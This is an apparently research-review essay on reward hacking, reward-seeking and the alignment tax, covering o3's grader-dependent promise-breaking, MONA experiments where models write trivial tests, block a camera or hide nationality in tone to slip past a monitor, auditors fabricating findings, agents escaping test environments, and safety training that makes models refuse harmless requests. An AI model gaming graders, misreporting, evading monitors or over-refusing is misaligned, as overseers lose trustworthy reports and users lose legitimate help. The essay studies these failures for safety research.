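| World model | A separate network predicts observations | None needed, because the proof checker gives exact results | No separate part, though pretraining teaches the model a great deal about the world |
| Source of reward | A network that predicts people's ratings of a future | The proof checker | Tests and other graders of finished work, along with human preferences |
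| Policy | Suggests which branches to search | Suggests proof steps | Chooses each action directly |
| Value function | Scores the futures that the search reaches | Estimates how much of the proof remains | None in R1's method, though some other methods use one in training |
| Search in training | Yes, and the policy learns to imitate it | Yes | Usually none; the model makes many complete attempts |
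| Search when acting | Over predicted futures | Over proof steps | Usually none; the model acts, reads the result and continues |

AlphaProof's search had clearly separate steps, exact knowledge of where each one leads, and a definite test of success, all of which DeepSeek's search lacked. MuZero and similar programs have shown that a learned model can replace exact rules in games. But a company planning a product launch by tree search would have neither exact rules nor millions of practice launches from which to learn a model.

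The 2022 picture of a tuned language model best describes how the leading agents choose their actions. It is less accurate about rewards, which in that picture come from human feedback. Byrnes, who expected rewards for things like correct answers to math problems, was closer on that point.

The benchmark's reward resembles that of the leading 2026 systems in one important respect, because its raters judge results without having to follow the steps that produced them. Those systems mostly lack the benchmark's separate planning machinery.

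A language model can still plan. Before it changes a program, it may write down two possible changes, work out what each would do and choose the better one, using its knowledge from pretraining as a world model. But developers can't inspect that world model separately, show people all the futures the model considered, or set how many plans it compares. They can read the written reasoning, but it may leave out things that affected the choice.

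### Which failures need a planner

A system can choose actions by searching over predicted futures, learn from the results of past actions, or do both. A chess program with hand-written rules for judging positions only searches, while R1 learned from results but does not search a tree. Christiano's planner did both, so the dangers he described in 2018 don't all apply equally to a system that does only one.

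Faking good results requires only a score that depends on appearances and a process that finds high scores. In the greenhouse, a planner that understands the camera's software can work out, without trying it, that playing a recording would earn full marks. An agent that learns from results has to try the recording first. If 1 in 10,000 attempts happens to involve it, a training run of a million attempts will include about 100 that do, and each will earn a high reward, so the agent may end up using the same trick.

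The two systems differ most over tricks that can succeed only once. An agent can't learn by repetition to overpower its owners, because its first success would end the training. It would have to work out a plan from things it had already learned, such as that getting around a restriction tends to raise its score. A planner might find the plan in its first search. Separate search therefore makes sudden failure easier, but an agent that reasons well in words could fail suddenly too.

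Christiano's worry about scores for unfamiliar futures depends more heavily on search. The planner uses its learned reward function whenever it acts, so it keeps looking for futures that the function wrongly rates highly. A language-model agent ordinarily doesn't use its reward function after training, so errors in that function affect the agent only if it encountered them in training or learned a general habit of looking for them.

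*Training Alignment Auditors via Reinforcement Learning* (Rosu and Wang, 2026) describes such errors in a model without a planner. The researchers trained a small Claude model to question other models and uncover bad behaviour. One reward depended on how concerning the findings looked, and another on a pass-or-fail test of whether the auditor found a behaviour planted in the model. The auditor learned to exploit both rewards by manufacturing alarming findings or announcing conclusions it hadn't established. The researchers then had a judge compare two investigations of the same model, and included many models with no hidden behaviour. Trained this way, the small auditor matched a much larger model overall and seldom raised false alarms.

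The researchers could notice the problem here because they knew which models had something to hide, which the owners of a company run by AI would not know. The case supports both Christiano's claim that a grader can mistake good appearances for good results and his hope that people can repair a reward function once they see what is wrong with it.

Either kind of system can develop wrong goals, though one with a separate search has more planning ability to pursue them. The danger of many systems failing together depends mainly on how many important jobs people give to copies of the same model, and not on search or outcome rewards.

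Reuters reported in December 2026 that Anthropic and OpenAI had both disclosed incidents in which AI agents got out of test environments and hacked other systems.

### Asking what a model thinks its grader wants

A model that tries to please its grader behaves just like one that tries to do what people want, as long as the grader rewards what people want. *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer et al., 2026), by researchers at OpenAI and the safety organisation Apollo Research, presents a way to tell the two kinds of model apart. The researchers call a model *reward-seeking* to the extent that its behaviour depends on what it believes the grader rewards.

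The researchers couldn't simply tell a model what its grader wanted, because in some trials the model recognised the test and said it should side with users since graders would reward that. Instead, they changed the model's beliefs by training it further on thousands of invented documents, such as news articles and company memos. Some described what OpenAI's grader rewarded, and others described what users or OpenAI's leaders preferred. None described how an AI responded to those preferences, since the model might then have copied that behaviour.

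A first version of the method gave misleading results. If a model learns that its grader likes a certain style of code, it may infer that users like it too, and adopt the style for their sake. The researchers therefore set the grader against another authority. In one copy of the model, they instilled the belief that the grader wants style f and users want the opposite. In a second copy, they reversed the two. The measure is

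gap = R(grader wants f, users don't) − R(users want f, grader doesn't),

where R is how often the copy uses style f. If the first copy uses it 70% of the time and the second 20%, the gap is 50 points in the grader's favour. A model that ignored both parties would have a gap of zero.

The researchers applied this to successive versions of o3, a reasoning model that OpenAI released in 2025. All came from a single training run aimed at capabilities, without safety training. The styles were trivial, such as single or double quotation marks. Averaged over 14 sets of coding tasks, later versions sided more with the grader against users and against OpenAI's leaders. The results changed comparatively little when the conflict was between two other authorities, such as users and OpenAI's leaders, so a general increase in obedience does not alone explain the shift toward the grader.

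Another test concerns honesty. The model promises a supervisor not to use a certain tool, then finds it can't finish the job without it.

| Version of o3 | Broke the promise, believing the grader rewards finishing | Broke the promise, believing the grader rewards honesty |
|---|---|---|
| Early in the run | 40% | 24% |
| Late in the run | 87% | 9% |

Believing that the grader rewards finishing multiplied the odds of a broken promise by about two in the early version and by nearly 70 in the late one. The late version had broken the promise about as often before it read any documents, so the documents didn't make it less honest. They showed that it would keep its word if it thought it would be graded on doing so. A developer who saw only the 9% might conclude that the model had become honest.

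*Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs*, the researchers' shorter account, describes a similar result from a second test, in which the model faces bad consequences unless it falsifies reports to a regulator.

To check the method, the researchers trained one model to please the grader, one to please users and one to please OpenAI's leaders. On short programming tasks, the method correctly identified which authority each model served. They also tested models that Redwood Research, another safety organisation, had trained to cheat on tests. In one, the gap in the grader's favour rose from 33 points to 86. It rose much less in another, which had not taken up cheating as fully.

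This is good evidence that a model can come to depend on its grader's wishes during reinforcement learning, without any tree search. It is weaker evidence about the models people use, because developers add safety training before release. Even within one training run, the trend was stronger on some tasks than on others. The method also can't distinguish a model that values the grader's approval for its own sake from one that wants it as a way to protect some other goal. Kokotajlo feared the second kind, which would be more dangerous once no one was grading.

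Højmark and colleagues cite Anthropic's finding that a newer model, Claude Opus 4.8, showed internal signs of awareness of a grader in about 5% of sampled training episodes, including some in which it wrote nothing about grading. In Claude Fable 5, also newer, this unspoken awareness grew during training, and suppressing it lowered the model's reward, which suggests it was helping the model score well. Awareness alone isn't reward-seeking, though, because a model can recognise what a grader rewards and still do something else.

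In 2018 Christiano worried that a planner might only learn to appear helpful. The o3 results suggest that rewarding outcomes is enough to cause this problem, even without a planner.

### Why varied training might make this worse

Reinforcement learning can make a habit more common even when nobody rewards it directly. Suppose 30% of a model's attempts include some thought about the grader, and those attempts succeed more often. If a round of training therefore makes each of them 1.4 times as likely, their share rises to 42%, even though the grader never saw the thought.

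Biologists describe the same process in evolution with the *Price equation*. Let w be the factor by which training multiplies the probability of an output, and s a measure of how strongly the output shows some trait. Since w averages 1, the change in the trait's average is

Δs̄ = Cov(w, s) + E[w Δs].

The first term measures whether outputs with the trait became more common, and the second measures whether the same outputs now show more of it. In the example, the first term is 0.12, the rise from 30% to 42%, and the second is zero.

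*Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training* (2026) tests the equation on features inside a language model as it learns to solve school arithmetic problems. The experimenters rewarded only correct answers and kept the early layers of the network fixed, which made the second term zero. Over 20 rounds of training, the equation's predictions closely matched the measured changes, both for features that initially correlated with correct answers and for those that correlated with wrong ones. This confirms that the equation tracks the changes correctly in a small case, but it doesn't show which traits will correlate with reward in a frontier model.

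Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026), by van der Weij and colleagues, offers a more general framework for measuring these pressures. It predicts that if developers spend the same computation on more varied tasks, training will favour strategies that work across all of them, such as seeking reward. *Physics of RL* reaches a similar conclusion from a toy model, in which enough task variety can make reward-seeking dominant even if it is very rare at the start.

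A simple calculation shows how this could happen. Suppose a training run can double the frequency of a useful habit 24 times. Suppose also that a trick that works on only one kind of task starts out 100,000 times as common on that task as the general habit of asking what the grader wants. The run reinforces the general habit on every kind of task but reinforces each trick only on the kind where it works.

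| Kinds of task | Doublings for each trick | Which is more common at the end |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 24 | The trick, by 100,000 to 1 |
| 2 | 12 | The trick, by 24 to 1 |
| 4 | 6 | Asking what the grader wants, by 2.6 to 1 |
| 12 | 2 | Asking what the grader wants, by 42 to 1 |

If this is roughly right, training across a million environments is close to ideal for producing reward-seekers. But for the same reason, it also favours any other strategy that works in every environment, including honestly trying to do what the user asked. The two strategies earn the same reward except when a grader rewards something the user didn't want. The honest strategy then scores lower, so developers have good reason to correct grader errors even when they look harmless.

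The o3 result may not hold for every model. *Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?* (vigji, 2026) repeated the measurement on Olmo 3, an open model whose developers published versions from before and after its training on checkable answers, and didn't find the effect. Olmo 3 probably had much less of this training than o3, perhaps too little for reward-seeking to take over. Or the effect might depend on something particular to OpenAI's tasks. A better test would train copies of one model with equal amounts of computation, some on a few kinds of task and some on many, and measure the gap in each.

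## What aligned training has cost in experiments

*Process supervision* gives a model feedback on each step of its reasoning. Since 2022, researchers have measured what developers give up by using it instead of rewarding final answers.

### Grading steps instead of answers

Uesato, Kushman and colleagues (2022), in *Solving math word problems with process- and outcome-based feedback*, trained copies of one 70-billion-parameter language model on school arithmetic. Some copies earned reward only for correct final answers. Others imitated worked solutions or learned from people's judgments of individual steps. The researchers counted wrong final answers and *trace errors*, which are correct answers that the model reached through at least one wrong step.

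| How the model learned | How it chose among 96 attempts | Wrong final answers | Trace errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reward for final answers | Most common answer | 23.5% | 19.8% |
| Imitating worked solutions | Most common answer | 22.3% | 11.4% |
| Reward for final answers | Reward model trained on final answers | 16.6% | 12.4% |
| Imitation, then reward for good steps | Reward model trained on steps | 12.9% | 3.8% |
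| Imitation, then reward from a model trained on final answers | The same reward model | 12.7% | 3.4% |

Feedback on steps did not reduce accuracy and removed most of the hidden mistakes, though it required more labelling. A reward model trained only on final answers worked about as well as one trained on steps. Its scores matched people's judgments of the steps more closely than they matched the final-answer labels it was trained on, probably because a wrong step in school arithmetic usually makes the answer wrong, so checking the steps is a good way to predict the result. Uesato and colleagues caution that the effect may not carry over to other problems.

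In *Let's Verify Step by Step*, Lightman, Kosaraju and colleagues (2023) used harder mathematics and a model based on GPT-4. They collected 800,000 human labels for steps in 75,000 solutions and trained a reward model on them. The reward model then picked the best of many solutions to each test problem, and its picks were correct for 78.2% of the problems. It beat a baseline reward model trained only on final answers at every number of solutions tested. On 234 questions from recent exams, the step-trained model scored 72.9% and the baseline 63.8%.

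The two reward models had learned from different sets of solutions, so Lightman and colleagues also ran a controlled comparison of smaller models, using a large reward model in place of the human labellers. Grading steps again gave better results with any amount of data. They call this a negative alignment tax, because the method that is easier to supervise also works better.

The lead grew as the reward models chose among more solutions, up to 1,860 per problem. This is encouraging because the benchmark's search becomes more dangerous as it compares more plans. But the solutions came from a model that had never trained against the grader. *VeriGate* (2026) warns that a model trained directly on step-by-step scores can exploit the grader's flaws without reasoning any better, a problem DeepSeek had already found with R1.

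Human labels for individual steps are also expensive. *Inducing Process Supervision from Outcome-Only Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes a way to do without them. A model reasons through a finished solution, predicts whether its answer is right, and receives a reward if the prediction is correct. Because checking individual steps improves these predictions, training reinforces it. If this works on harder problems, it would remove most of the labour cost, but the method needs answers that someone can check.

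### One step at a time

Grading every step doesn't stop a model from setting up a trick several steps ahead, because ordinary reinforcement learning also credits a harmless-looking step if it leads to a high reward later. Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2025), in *MONA*, call such tricks *multi-step reward hacking*. Their method removes the incentive to learn these tricks, even if nobody can recognise them.

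In a situation s, ordinary reinforcement learning favours the action a that maximises

r(s, a) + expected later rewards.

MONA, which stands for "myopic optimization with non-myopic approval", favours the action that maximises

r(s, a) + A(s, a).

Here r is the immediate reward and A is an overseer's estimate of how much the action will help later. The overseer has to judge without seeing what the action led to. This makes MONA a form of approval-based training, which Christiano proposed in 2014.

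On the frosty night in the greenhouse, heating at six earns 0.8 points by seven o'clock and not heating earns 1.0. Suppose the grower has read the forecast and judges that a greenhouse at 23 °C is worth 4.0 further points and one at 21 °C is worth 2.4. The computer then learns to heat, because heating totals 4.8 points and not heating totals 3.4. If the grower missed the forecast and values both temperatures equally, the computer leaves the heater off and ends the night with 3.4.

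Suppose the computer could save a good thermometer reading at six and replay it at midnight. Saving the reading earns no reward by itself, but ordinary reinforcement learning would still reinforce it because the replay earns reward later. MONA would reinforce it only if the grower saw some use in it.

Farquhar and colleagues prove that MONA finds the best possible policy if the overseer's foresight is perfect. If the approvals reflect how well the overseer would do from each situation onwards, the trained system does at least as well as the overseer and can do better. For example, a grower who never heats a warm greenhouse at six out of habit scores 3.4, and so does a system that imitates the grower perfectly. But if the grower handles the later hours well and knows what a warmer greenhouse is worth at seven, a system trained with MONA learns to heat at six and scores 4.8.

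### MONA's three test environments

Farquhar and colleagues compared MONA with ordinary reinforcement learning in three environments, using the same feedback for both. They designed each environment so that a system could cheat by combining two or more steps.

In the first environment, a Gemini 1.5 Flash model wrote ten tests for a programming problem and then a program to pass them. A grader checked that the tests were valid and correct, but not that they covered the whole problem. With ordinary reinforcement learning, the model learned to write trivial tests, such as ones that all had the same correct output, and then a program that did little more than pass them. It earned a high reward, but its programs did badly on a separate set of good tests. The model trained with MONA earned less reward but wrote better programs.

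The same Gemini model reviewed invented loan applications. It first rewrote each application without the applicant's nationality, then decided on the loan from the rewritten text alone. The researchers built the data so that nationality always predicted the right decision and cash flow predicted it 70% of the time. The model trained by ordinary reinforcement learning encoded nationality in the tone of its rewrites. It described a Welsh applicant's finances favourably and an English applicant's identical finances with doubts, and a monitor that looked for mentions of nationality almost never flagged the text. The MONA model scored about as well as possible without using nationality.

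The remaining environment is a small grid on which an agent is meant to push one box into a hole. A camera ends the game when it sees a box go in, but the agent can block the camera with one box and then score with both. *Extending MONA in Camera Dropbox* (Heath, 2026) reproduces the released results for the version with a neural network. Agents trained with ordinary reinforcement learning cheated 91.5% of the time and behaved as intended 7.7% of the time, while those trained with MONA never cheated and behaved as intended 99.9% of the time.

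Training with MONA lost nothing the designers wanted in the programming and camera environments, because the extra reward there came from fooling the grader. In the loan environment, however, using nationality did improve the predictions, so a lender that refused to use it would lose money to one that used it. An honest system can be at this kind of disadvantage even if its training works perfectly, so a better alignment method wouldn't remove it.

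### What MONA gives up

MONA can miss good strategies that its overseer undervalues, which is the risk Silver and Sutton warned of in judging actions in advance. In a 2016 Go match against the champion Lee Sedol, DeepMind's AlphaGo made a move that experts took for a blunder and later recognised as brilliant. Farquhar and colleagues think it would be hard, perhaps impossible, for MONA to learn such a move.

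None of the three environments measures this loss. In each, the overseer's feedback was good enough to produce the behaviour the designers wanted, so the experiments test whether MONA avoids bad surprises, not how many good ones it misses. The researchers also built the environments so that ordinary training would lead to cheating, which favours MONA. They left another environment, in which two agents bid in auctions, out of their main results. They expected ordinary reinforcement learning to teach the agents to collude, but the agents settled on the same honest bidding as under MONA.

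A developer can recover some performance by letting the system optimise over a horizon of several steps before relying on the overseer's estimate. In the camera environment, an agent with a less accurate overseer needed a longer horizon to do its job, and a longer horizon also made cheating more likely. Even with a very inaccurate overseer, some horizon gave good performance without cheating. But the researchers could identify that horizon because they knew what cheating looked like, and MONA is supposed to work without that knowledge.

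Showing the overseer more of the results doesn't solve the problem either. Farquhar and colleagues tried having a fixed copy of the model make a decision from each rewritten loan application, then basing approval of the rewrite on that decision. The model learned to signal the applicant's nationality to the copy through the tone of the rewrite, and the cheating returned. If the overseer watched every outcome and calculated approval from it, the method would become ordinary reinforcement learning.

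MONA also doesn't prevent tricks that take only one step. The programming model could still have written a program that looks up the expected answer to each test. Farquhar and colleagues consider such tricks easier to catch. They don't recommend MONA for current systems, which they think developers can still monitor and correct.

In practice, a trained model would often provide the overseer's judgment, as in most training on human feedback. Heath tested this in the camera environment by training one network to predict intended behaviour and another to predict cheating, then using the difference between their predictions as approval. The best version never cheated, but it behaved as intended only 11.9% of the time, compared with 99.9% for exact approval.

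The comparison behind this apparently enormous cost is uneven, because Heath's best run had 1,536 training steps and the original experiments had about a million. Heath attributes the poor performance to too little training. The experiment shows that the tools work, but it provides little evidence about whether learned approval would be safe, because an agent that can hardly push a box into a hole has had few chances to learn to cheat.

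### The tax on safety training

Most measurements of the alignment tax address the simpler question of how much ability a model loses when developers train it to be honest or to refuse dangerous requests. In *A General Language Assistant as a Laboratory for Alignment*, Askell, Bai and colleagues (2021) found that modest interventions, such as a well-chosen prompt, did not reduce the performance of large models compared with the same models without the intervention.

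OpenAI's InstructGPT paper found a clearer loss in 2022. The version of GPT-3 tuned on human feedback did worse than the original on some standard tests of reading comprehension and translation. Mixing some of the original pretraining data into the reinforcement learning recovered much of the loss but not all of it. *A Comprehensive Survey on Trustworthiness in Reasoning with Large Language Models* (2025) reports that Lin and colleagues later found similar losses and got the best results from merging models.

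Losses were much larger in reasoning models. In *Safety Tax*, Huang, Hu and colleagues (2025) trained s1.1-32B, an open model that had already learned to reason at length, on 1,000 examples of refusing harmful requests. One set of examples had a fixed short thought before each refusal, and the other had long reasoning.

| Version of the model | Average on three reasoning tests | Harmful answers |
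|---|---|---|
| Before reasoning training | 40.8% | 16.7% |
| After reasoning training | 63.4% | 60.4% |
| After adding short refusals | 32.5% | 0.8% |
| After adding reasoned refusals | 56.3% | 30.8% |

Training on short refusals made the model safe but erased everything it had gained from learning to reason. The training took ten minutes on eight chips and added almost no computation, so the method would have looked competitive to anyone who counted only computation.

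Safety training can also lower a model's test scores without making it safer. When Huang and colleagues trained another model, LIMO-32B, on the reasoned refusals, its score on a graduate-level science test fell from 49.5% to 41.4%, while its share of harmful answers rose slightly, from 29.5% to 30.5%.

Later work suggests that much of this loss came from the choice of training data. Xie, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Safety Tax via Distribution-Grounded Refinement in Large Reasoning Models*, suspected that a model loses ability by imitating text very unlike its own. They had a 7-billion-parameter reasoning model restate each safety example in its own words, then trained it on the restated examples. The model averaged 57.8% before safety training, 18.5% after training on the original short refusals, and 48.7% after training on the restated ones. Restating the refusals also lowered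 average safety from 99.5% to 96.3%. Restating helped much less with a set of more carefully reasoned examples, raising the average from 40.7% to 44.1%.

### Removing the conflict during training

Sun, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *SAVeR²*, try to prevent the loss while it is happening. They define the tax as

T = max(0, reasoning score before − reasoning score after),

so a model that improves pays a tax of zero. They train on safety and reasoning together. At each step, let u be the change to the network that would improve safety and v the change that would improve reasoning. If the two conflict, meaning that u · v is negative, they replace u with

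u − (u · v / |v|²) v.

For example, if the best direction for reasoning, v, is (1, 0) and the safety change, u, is (−0.5, 1), the corrected safety change is (0, 1). The correction removes the −0.5 that would harm reasoning and leaves the rest of the change intact. This protects reasoning only for small enough steps, because the best direction for reasoning may change along the way.

| Model size (parameters) | Training examples | Average on five tests, before → after | General knowledge test, before → after |
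|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 billion | 1,000 | 45.9 → 47.4 | 41.4 → 40.0 |
| 7 billion | 2,000 | 65.5 → 64.8 | 48.6 → 50.4 |
| 14 billion | 3,000 | 73.4 → 73.8 | 67.7 → 64.6 |
| 671 billion | 15,000 | – | 86.6 → 85.3 |

At the three smaller model sizes, the average safety score rose from between 31% and 66% to between 83% and 94%, while the average reasoning score hardly changed. One of the five reasoning tests is a contest with only 30 problems, so one more correct answer raises the average by 0.67 points, about as much as it changed for the 7- and 14-billion-parameter models. Although its average hardly changed, the 7-billion-parameter model's score on one programming test fell from 39.8% to 33.7%.

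Aligned training can also make a model refuse harmless requests, a drawback that the definition of T leaves out. On prompts that merely resemble harmful ones, such as how to kill a computer process, the original model refused 4.7% of the time. Sun and colleagues' model refused 47.7%, or 22.3% after extra training on harmless prompts. A customer would notice these refusals much sooner than a one-point change in a mathematics score. The 7-billion-parameter model's safety scores in the main comparison match those of the version that refused 47.7%, so its good reasoning average probably belongs to that version too.

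### Ten failures and one overlooked cost

In August 2026, Chen, Wen and Kirchner, in *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures*, reported on AI agents that searched for training methods to correct ten faults in small open models, including deception, sycophancy and reward hacking. Each method had about 30 minutes of training on one chip and could not copy a stronger model's answers. The researchers scored it by the share of the possible improvement that it achieved,

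(score after − score before) / (perfect score − score before).

For example, if a model is honest in half of the cases before training and in 91% afterwards, training has closed 82% of the gap to full honesty. The best methods that Chen and colleagues report closed between 26% of the gap, for sycophancy, and 96%, for reward hacking. The agents tried roughly 40 to 220 methods per fault. At about $4 an hour for each of five agents, two days of searching cost less than $1,000 in model use, not counting the chips. Once a method is found, other developers can apply it without repeating the search.

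The researchers rejected any method that clearly damaged general knowledge, arithmetic or the ability to follow instructions. General knowledge held steady or improved with eight of the ten winning methods, and arithmetic did with seven. Instruction-following fell with all ten, by between 9.5 and 12 points for five of the faults, including deception and jailbreaks.

Chen and colleagues point out that each drop is within the margin of error, and that their check could miss any loss smaller than about 11 to 13 points. But all ten scores fell, which would happen only about once in a thousand times if each were equally likely to rise or fall. The actual odds are less extreme because the ten experiments share test prompts and some of the models, but a real loss still seems the best explanation.

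The search may have made the loss worse. The agents kept whatever improved the safety score and passed the capability test, so they had no reason to avoid a drop in capability too small for the test to detect. This resembles the greenhouse computer's search for highly rated plans, with a weak capability test in place of the camera. A larger test would help, but the agents would still have a reason to give up abilities it didn't cover.

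In another experiment, Claude Sonnet 5 wrote training data for an early version of the stronger Claude Opus 4.8. After training on about 2,400 examples, that version scored 65% on an alignment audit, close to the released model's 72%. This suggests that correcting known faults can take little data, even in models near the frontier. Both scores measure alignment, so the experiment doesn't show how much ability the model lost in training.

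### How the baseline moved

Nobody had built Christiano's benchmark, and experiments can only use systems that exist. Researchers can learn different things from a low alignment tax depending on which system the safer one had to match.

| Source | What the safer system had to match | What a tax of zero would establish |
|---|---|---|
| Christiano, 2018 | A hypothetical planner that may far exceed human ability | Developers lose nothing by giving up the most capable unsafe design |
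| Lightman and colleagues | A reward model trained on final answers | Grading steps is as good a way to choose answers |
| Farquhar and colleagues | The same system trained by ordinary reinforcement learning | Relying on the overseer's foresight loses nothing on that task |
| Huang and colleagues, Xie and colleagues, Sun and colleagues | The same reasoning model before safety training | The added training did no damage to the abilities tested |
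| Chen and colleagues | The same small model before further training | Correcting one known fault did no damage to the abilities tested |

Let B be the performance of the best unsafe system, M that of an existing model without safety training, and S that of the same model with it. Then

B − S = (B − M) + (M − S).

Studies of the safety tax measure only M − S. If B is 100, M is 60 and S is 59, the tax is 1 point and the safe system is 41 points behind the benchmark. If S is instead 61, the tax is −1 point, but the safe system is still 39 points behind. A negative tax is good news about safety training, but the size of B − S depends on whether anyone can build a much better unsafe system.

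The reasoning-model studies also use "safe" in a different sense, mostly to mean that a model refuses harmful requests, which a person can usually check. Teaching a model to refuse more requests doesn't help people notice when a planner has fooled them, so even perfect refusal with no loss of performance would not address Christiano's main problem.

The new baselines aren't completely unsafe, either. Chen and colleagues call their starting models untrained, but the models' developers had already tuned them to follow instructions. Huang and colleagues' reasoning model also began as an instruction-tuned model. The experiments therefore measure only the performance lost to additional training, not any lost to the earlier training.

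The newer comparison is more useful to a company deciding whether to release a model this month. The company already has the model and can choose whether to add safety training, but it cannot choose whether to have a superhuman planner. A low alignment tax makes skipping the training less tempting. The company faces a different choice when it decides how to train its next model, because it could then limit reward for outcomes and a rival might not. The MONA experiments come closest to that choice, since the leading companies now train their agents with ordinary reinforcement learning.

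### What it would take to measure how overhead scales

A single drop in a test score can't show whether alignment's share of resources falls towards zero, as Christiano's test requires. Researchers would first have to express the drop as extra computation. Let P₀(C) be the performance of ordinary training with computation C, and P₁(C) that of the safe method. The overhead k is the number for which

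P₁(kC) = P₀(C).

Suppose a score rises by 5 points with every tenfold increase in computation, and the safe method trails by 1 point. To reach the same score, the safe method needs k = 10^(1/5), or about 1.6, times as much computation, which means a delay of about four months if effective compute grows fourfold a year. If the gap stays at 1 point as systems grow, k stays at 1.6 and the method fails Christiano's test. If the gap shrinks to a tenth of a point, k falls to about 1.05.

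To find out which of these happens, researchers would need to train both kinds of system at several sizes, tune each with equal effort, and compare versions that are equally safe. Of Huang and colleagues' two sets of refusals, the one with the lower tax left almost a third of harmful requests answered, so its lower tax partly reflects less safety. The comparison should count human labels and wrongly refused requests as well as computation. Otherwise, a method could seem to have a low tax because it uses less computation, even if it needs more labels or wrongly refuses more requests.

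Sun and colleagues' results come closest to such a series, since they cover models from 1.5 billion to 671 billion parameters. The only capability test they report at all four sizes is the general knowledge test. Training changed its scores by −1.4, +1.8, −3.1 and −1.3 points, from the smallest model to the largest, with no visible trend. The number of training examples grew 15-fold while model size grew almost 450-fold. This would be promising if the researchers had measured the smallest number of examples that worked, but they chose the numbers themselves, and the largest model is from a different family than the others.

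Any such series would also need tasks in which ordinary training finds good strategies that the overseer can't foresee. Go would be suitable because the final score shows who won. Researchers could train networks of increasing size with MONA, using an amateur's approval of each move, and compare them with networks trained to win. They could then repeat the experiment with an amateur helped by weaker networks. If the amateur's judgment stops the MONA networks from improving beyond some level, extra computation won't close the gap, and k has no finite value above that level. Christiano hoped that amplification would keep raising that level as the networks improved.
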